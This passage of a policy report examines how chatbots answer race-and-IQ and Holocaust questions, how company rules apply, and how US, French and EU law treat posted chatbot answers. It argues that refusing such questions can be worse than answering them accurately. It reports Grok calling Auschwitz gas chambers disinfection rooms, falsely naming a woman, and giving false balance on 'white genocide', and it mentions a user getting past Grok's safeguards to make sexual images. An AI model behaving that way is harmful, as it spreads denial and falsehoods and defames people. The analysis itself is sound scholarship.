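| "I can't help with that. This question promotes harmful stereotypes." | A short question and a rebuke. It contains no claim about genes, but a movement could use it as evidence that the subject is forbidden. |
| "No." | A flat denial. Opponents of race science could post it as proof, while believers could blame the chatbot's programming. |
| "Some researchers think genes explain much of the gap. IQ is partly heritable, and average scores do differ between the groups. However, heritability within a group doesn't show why two groups differ, and no study has shown that genes cause this gap." | A fair summary if the whole reply is visible. The first two sentences alone would look like a chatbot making the hereditarian case. |
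| "A yes or no would mislead you, because no study has shown that genes cause this gap or ruled out every genetic effect. Heritability within a group can't tell us why two groups' averages differ. The gap has narrowed too quickly for genetic change to explain, so the environment must affect its size." | An explanation of the evidence. Each sentence remains accurate if someone crops out the others. |

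The one-word reply "no" is closer to the evidence than "yes", but readers could take it to mean that scientists have proved there is no genetic contribution. It also implies that a chatbot can settle the matter in one word.

Every statement in the third reply is true. Its weakness is that it presents the hereditarian argument first and leaves the objections until the end. A model that tries to be balanced by giving each side its own sentences will often write this way.

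A hereditarian could still post the first sentence of the fourth reply and emphasise its second half, that studies have not ruled out every genetic effect. The model could prevent that only by leaving out a true statement, which would make the answer less honest for everyone else. Because the sentence contains both halves of the point, anyone who wants to use the second half alone has to visibly cut the sentence. Hereditarians would also dispute the first half and cite papers of their own. The model could then discuss those papers, which would be more useful to an onlooker than a verdict.

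### The censorship story and the supply of quotations

Opponents of refusals argue that refusing makes the movement's claims look like forbidden truths and sends users to more permissive chatbots. There is some evidence for this. For example, far-right Telegram groups recommended other chatbots because of ChatGPT's supposed bias. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that a user who gets nothing from Gemini might ask Grok. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, flat refusals reduced people's willingness to use the chatbot again more than any other response did.

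None of this shows how many people switch. FitzGerald and colleagues did not follow any users, and Zheng's participants were playing a role and had no other chatbot to turn to. Committed believers might also leave after an accurate answer, since they treat disagreement as interference, just as they do a refusal. People who haven't made up their minds are the most likely to benefit from an answer instead of a refusal.

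The argument against answering is that it gives the movement something to quote. A determined user can already get a quotation from Uncensored AI or Arya, so a refusal by ChatGPT doesn't prevent this. But an endorsement from ChatGPT would probably impress outsiders more, because it would look like an admission. Mainstream companies therefore have good reason to make sure their models don't endorse race science, even though other chatbots will.

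A model can discuss a subject without endorsing a movement's claims about it. An accurate explanation of why heritability within groups doesn't explain the gap between them gives extremists little to quote, and it tells an undecided reader more than a refusal would. Answering is harder to justify when the model is likely to get the facts wrong. In NewsGuard's 2025 test, chatbots refused less often, and the additional answers included slightly more falsehoods than debunkings. If a rumour is new and has few reliable sources, the model should reply that it can't yet confirm the claim. That reply isn't justified for the Holocaust, the great replacement or Lynn's national IQ scores, because researchers have already examined the evidence in detail.

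Grok's public replies on X need the most care, because they are short and appear in threads where people are already arguing. A model answering there can't include every qualification, but it can put the best-supported statement first, name a source that readers can check, and leave out any sentence that would mislead on its own.

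## What do company rules and the law say?

Chatbot companies' written rules mostly govern what a model writes, and cover much less of what people do with its answers. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to rank the races by intelligence "for a post". The request presupposes that races can be ranked this way. It is clear that the user plans to post the answer, but not whether they want to promote the ranking or ridicule it.

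### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI has revised it several times, and the blogger thezvi lists the headings of the February 2025 version in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under those headings, a model should avoid hateful content directed at protected groups and should not contribute to extremist agendas that promote violence. No topic is forbidden within such limits, so the model should answer a question about race and IQ. It should also not lie, so it should not accept a premise it knows to be false.

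The Spec also makes an objective point of view the model's default, but users can change it, for example by asking for the hereditarian case as its supporters would put it. Users cannot change the rule against hateful content. A ranking of races as naturally better or worse would probably break that rule, while a sourced account of average test scores would not. The Spec also allows the model to transform sensitive material that the user supplies, so someone could paste in a race science article, request a summary and post the summary as ChatGPT's own finding.

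According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, developers who build on OpenAI's models may not present a chatbot as neutral while secretly using it to push an agenda. Gab's instructions to its chatbot Arya would break that rule if Arya ran on an OpenAI model. The Model Spec also forbids models from steering users by leaving out important perspectives. Neither rule covers a user who crops the answer afterwards.

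### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, though the company admits Claude may not always live up to it. In a post on election safeguards, Anthropic explains that one of the constitution's principles is to treat political viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor".

The constitution limits that principle mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as it is for the Holocaust, Claude should state it plainly, even if some people will not like it.

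Under the constitution, Claude should handle suspected misuse by imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the response that would work best across all of them. Clear ill intent is a reason to decline. A user who asks for a ranking "for a post" has not shown ill intent, so Claude should probably explain why a ranking would mislead and describe the evidence. If the user had asked for a ranking to humiliate Black classmates, Claude could refuse.

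Anthropic also published an automated test of political even-handedness, which gives a model matching requests from opposing sides and compares the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about the same as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The method suits requests such as essays for and against a tax. It can't show whether two positions deserve equal treatment, so a model that argued equally well that the Holocaust happened and that it didn't could get a high score.

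### xAI and Google

xAI's acceptable use policy of January 2025 is short. It leaves people free to use the service as they see fit if they obey the law, harm nobody and respect the company's guardrails. The published system prompt for Grok 4 gives more direction. Its permission to ignore a format imposed on a subjective political question may not apply here, because a ranking by intelligence looks like a factual question. The prompt also tells Grok to seek sources from all sides and to treat subjective views in the media as biased. With race science, that could lead it to give hereditarian papers more weight than most geneticists would.

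Google's guidelines for Gemini bar output suggesting that protected groups are inferior. Gemini should offer a balanced overview of political subjects unless the user requests a particular perspective. Google enforced its policies on this subject when it removed the AI Overviews that repeated Richard Lynn's national IQ scores.

The table applies these rules to the test request. The last column is an inference from the rules and does not report how the products behave.

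| Company | Most relevant rule | Reply the rules favour |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No hateful content about protected groups | No ranking, but an account of the evidence |
| Anthropic | Choose the best response for everyone who might ask | No ranking, and an explanation of why it would mislead |
| xAI | Seek sources from all sides | Unclear, because the rules don't settle how much weight each side deserves |
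| Google | No suggestion that a protected group is inferior | No ranking, but possibly an overview of the dispute |

### Rules about posting an answer

Most of the companies' rules about sharing output address people who hide that a machine wrote it. OpenAI's terms of use forbid people to pass off its output as human work, and Google's prohibited use policy forbids doing so in order to deceive. These two rules don't address people who cite a chatbot as a neutral authority, because those people want everyone to know that a machine wrote the answer.

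OpenAI's sharing and publication policy, which dates from 2022, comes closest to covering posts that cite chatbot answers as neutral authority. It asks people who post output on social media to review it first, label it as AI-generated and attribute it to themselves or their company. Someone who posts a screenshot as the chatbot's independent verdict does not make that attribution. OpenAI's terms also warn users not to rely on output as their only source of factual information. But none of these rules requires users to publish the whole conversation or disclose how many times they asked.

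### The American neutrality order

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that models not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

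Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. So a loaded answer might not break the neutrality principle if the prompt was loaded or the instruction behind the answer was disclosed. The truth-seeking principle is harder to avoid. If Gab published an instruction telling Arya to call the Holocaust exaggerated, Arya's answers would still be false. America.gov's chatbot complied with the same principle when it confirmed that Joe Biden won the 2020 election.

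The order also opposes suppressing factual information about race. A race scientist could cite that phrase to demand that a chatbot rank races by IQ, but the order protects accurate information, and Lynn's average IQ estimate of 45.07 for Sierra Leone is not accurate.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies to put the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also obtain basic documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works, and provide a way for users to report output that violates the principles. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

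None of this regulates what ChatGPT tells the public, but federal contracts give companies a reason to take notice. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic publicised its political neutrality as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". According to FeedBagel's *Anthropic Details Efforts to Make Claude AI Politically Even-Handed*, the changes companies make in response are likely to reach their ordinary products too.

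### What American speech law allows

The government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. The First Amendment protects most racist speech and many false statements, including Holocaust denial, unless they fall into a narrow exception such as incitement to imminent violence, so Congress could not simply ban people from posting a chatbot's ranking of races.

The government would struggle to require private chatbots to be politically balanced. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that a state may correct the mix of views on a private platform because it thinks the mix is biased. Companies can argue that their choices about a model's answers deserve similar protection. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech.

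A person a chatbot falsely accuses has a better legal case than a group it insults. The woman Grok wrongly identified as the owner of the Steinberg account could try to sue for defamation, but American law gives people with Jewish surnames no comparable claim as a group.

### Holocaust denial in European law

Some forms of genocide denial are crimes in Europe. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to criminalise public denial or gross trivialisation of genocide, at least where it is likely to incite violence or hatred. Germany punishes Holocaust denial with up to five years in prison if it could disturb the public peace.

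Article 24 bis of France's 1881 press law punishes people who publicly contest the existence of crimes against humanity, as defined after the Second World War, with up to a year in prison and a €45,000 fine. France's constitutional court quotes the article in *Décision n° 2015-512 QPC* (2016). The article covers only public means of expression, so getting a denialist answer from a chatbot in a private chat is not this offence, but posting the answer publicly can be.

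The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la lutte contre le racisme* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the French government on bills, cites a 2013 ruling on insults and defamation, which held that a post was not public if only a very small group, chosen by its author and sharing a common interest, could see it. The Conseil d'État also notes that joining some large online groups takes little more than a subscription, so posts there can do as much harm as public ones. It nonetheless advised against tougher penalties for all non-public racist speech, because these could apply to conversations among family and friends. The government left those penalties out of the bill.

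Laws against Holocaust denial barely apply to the report's central case, because a table of supposed racial IQ scores does not deny the Holocaust. In France, such a table might count as incitement to hatred or a racial insult, depending on its wording and context, but it would be harder to prosecute if it were presented calmly.

### The Paris investigation

In November 2025, Grok claimed that the Auschwitz gas chambers were for disinfection. Several French ministers reported the reply to prosecutors as "manifestly illicit", according to The Independent. Two campaign groups, LDH and SOS Racisme, announced a complaint in *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025). Grok later wrote that the reply had been deleted, and according to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the chatbot was giving accurate answers about Auschwitz by that Friday.

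The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office was already investigating X. Prosecutors confirmed that they had added Grok's comments to that case and would analyse how the AI worked, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. The analysis could help establish what caused the comments.

On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's French offices and prosecutors summoned Musk for questioning, as AP's *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation* (2026) reports. The Paris prosecutor's office listed Holocaust denial among the suspected offences (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Musk did not appear for the interview on 20 April. He had welcomed a report that American justice officials were refusing to help the French, according to CP24's *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026).

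Prosecutors then took the case to investigating judges on 6 May. Their statement (Parquet de Paris, 2026) lists nine offences. Most concern sexual images or data, and the last is denial of a crime against humanity "facilitated by" Grok. Prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies (X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp and xAI) under formal investigation. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) explains that the judges could summon them to do this or, if they did not appear, issue a warrant with the same effect. When the investigation covered only the earlier allegations, Musk denied them and called it politically motivated.

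The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling for this step in a forthcoming book. It would not mean that Musk was guilty, and a trial would require a further decision.

The denial charge may require prosecutors to connect Grok's reply to a person, because French law does not currently make companies criminally liable for this kind of press offence. Prosecutors have not said which suspects they link to which offence. Musk owns the business, but nobody has shown that he ordered the reply or knew about it before Grok posted it.

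### A bill that would make companies liable

The *Projet de loi de cohésion républicaine* (Sénat, 2026), a government bill of 9 July, would close that gap by letting courts hold companies criminally liable for Holocaust denial and incitement to racial hatred under Article 8. Article 8 could not apply to Grok's 2025 reply, because France does not apply harsher criminal laws retroactively.

Article 4 would replace "contested" in the denial offence with "denied, minimised or outrageously trivialised". The Conseil d'État notes that courts already interpret the law this way. The new wording would make it clearer that a chatbot can break the law without denying the Holocaust outright. Grok's "skeptical" reply about six million deaths might count as minimisation, though it also called the tragedy undeniable.

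Article 7 of the French bill against racism and antisemitism would let designated police officers ask a website's host to remove material that obviously breaks the denial law and could seriously disturb public order. A host that failed to do so within 24 hours would risk a €150,000 fine or, if it is a company, a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover. The Senate is due to debate the bill on 14 December 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026).

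The Conseil d'État also says that such laws must restrict speech only in ways that are necessary, suitable and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights protects ideas that shock people and even some challenges to accepted history, but it has denied that protection to Holocaust denial and serious incitement. A law that forced chatbots to repeat an official account of every historical dispute would be much harder to defend than a law against Holocaust denial.

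### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act governs platforms that carry other people's content. It leaves the definition of illegal speech mainly to national law. A platform is generally not liable for a user's post until it knows the post is illegal, and then it must act quickly. Very large platforms such as X must also assess and reduce wider risks from their services. In January 2026 the European Commission opened a case under these rules into how X had assessed the risks of Grok, mainly in response to sexualised images.

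Grok's public replies fit this scheme badly because X does more than store a stranger's words. According to *Services de la société de l'information* (CJUE, 2026), a press release from the EU's Court of Justice, a June judgment held providers responsible for content they control. That case concerned pornographic sites and a driving-alert service, but a company has more control over its own chatbot's replies than over a user's screenshot. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relays unconfirmed reports that French magistrates might go further and treat X as a co-author of its users' offences.

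The AI Act requires the makers of models powerful enough to pose "systemic risks" to assess and reduce those risks, and its introductory text gives the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content as an example. It does not require models to be politically neutral. Some organisations must label AI-written text on matters of public interest, but people posting for personal reasons are exempt. A label would not discourage someone who cites a chatbot as a neutral authority.

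### The dispute over neutrality

Critics of company rules fear that a few firms will impose their ideology on everyone who asks a question. The Media Research Center (2026), a conservative monitoring group, raised this objection a week after Anthropic published its constitution. The group asked Claude whether AI should incorporate the First Amendment into its policies, and took the answer, "not directly", as a sign of danger to free speech. But the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Claude's answer was unremarkable.

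The group's objection to the constitution itself is stronger. Anthropic asks Claude to be sceptical of low-quality websites but says little about how to recognise them. A list of good and bad sources would not be enough, since respected journals published research based on Lynn's figures.

A demand for neutrality could also produce false balance. Grok's answers showed false balance in May 2025, when they described the claim of white genocide in South Africa as "highly debated". A company worried about seeming partisan could have its chatbot treat Holocaust denial the same way.

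Both sides can accept that a model should be even-handed about values and accurate about facts. They disagree about who decides whether a question is about values or facts, and extremist movements try to blur the difference. A rule that gives all opinions equal space helps someone who wants racial ranking to seem like a respectable opinion. A company that publishes its instructions still has to decide that some claims are false.

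Companies can also use neutrality as a legal defence. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu* reports that xAI sued a user accused of getting past Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of children. It interprets the suit as an attempt to present xAI as the supplier of a neutral tool, so that only users would be liable. That argument is weaker for political answers when the company has instructed its chatbot to distrust certain sources.

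### Who could answer for a screenshot?

The answer depends on what the screenshot contains, where someone posts it and who controlled the words.

| What appears online | United States | France |
|---|---|---|
| A user posts a chatbot's denial of the Holocaust as proof | Usually protected speech | The user could face prosecution, and a platform that knows of the post must act |
| Grok posts the denial under its own account | Usually no offence | Prosecutors are testing whether people or companies behind Grok are liable |
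| A user posts a chatbot's ranking of races | Usually protected speech | Not denial, but possibly incitement or insult |
| A chatbot falsely accuses a named person, and a user reposts it | The person could try to sue the maker and the user | The person could bring a defamation case |

A user who posts a chatbot's answer would probably gain little by arguing that the chatbot wrote it, because the user chose to publish it. A French court would also examine the context and the user's real intention, which would help a historian who posted the same answer in order to rebut it.

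Section 230 of a 1996 law gives American platforms strong protection from lawsuits over content that someone else provided, such as users' posts. X could rely on it if a user uploaded a ChatGPT screenshot, but would have more trouble relying on it for a reply that its sister company's model wrote. A chatbot's maker would face the same problem.

Chatbot makers have a much better defence when a user has cropped or forged an answer. If a user posted the scores from a racial ranking but cut ChatGPT's explanation of why the ranking was meaningless, OpenAI could use its records to show what ChatGPT wrote. The user would be responsible for the misleading version, though posting it would usually be legal in the United States.
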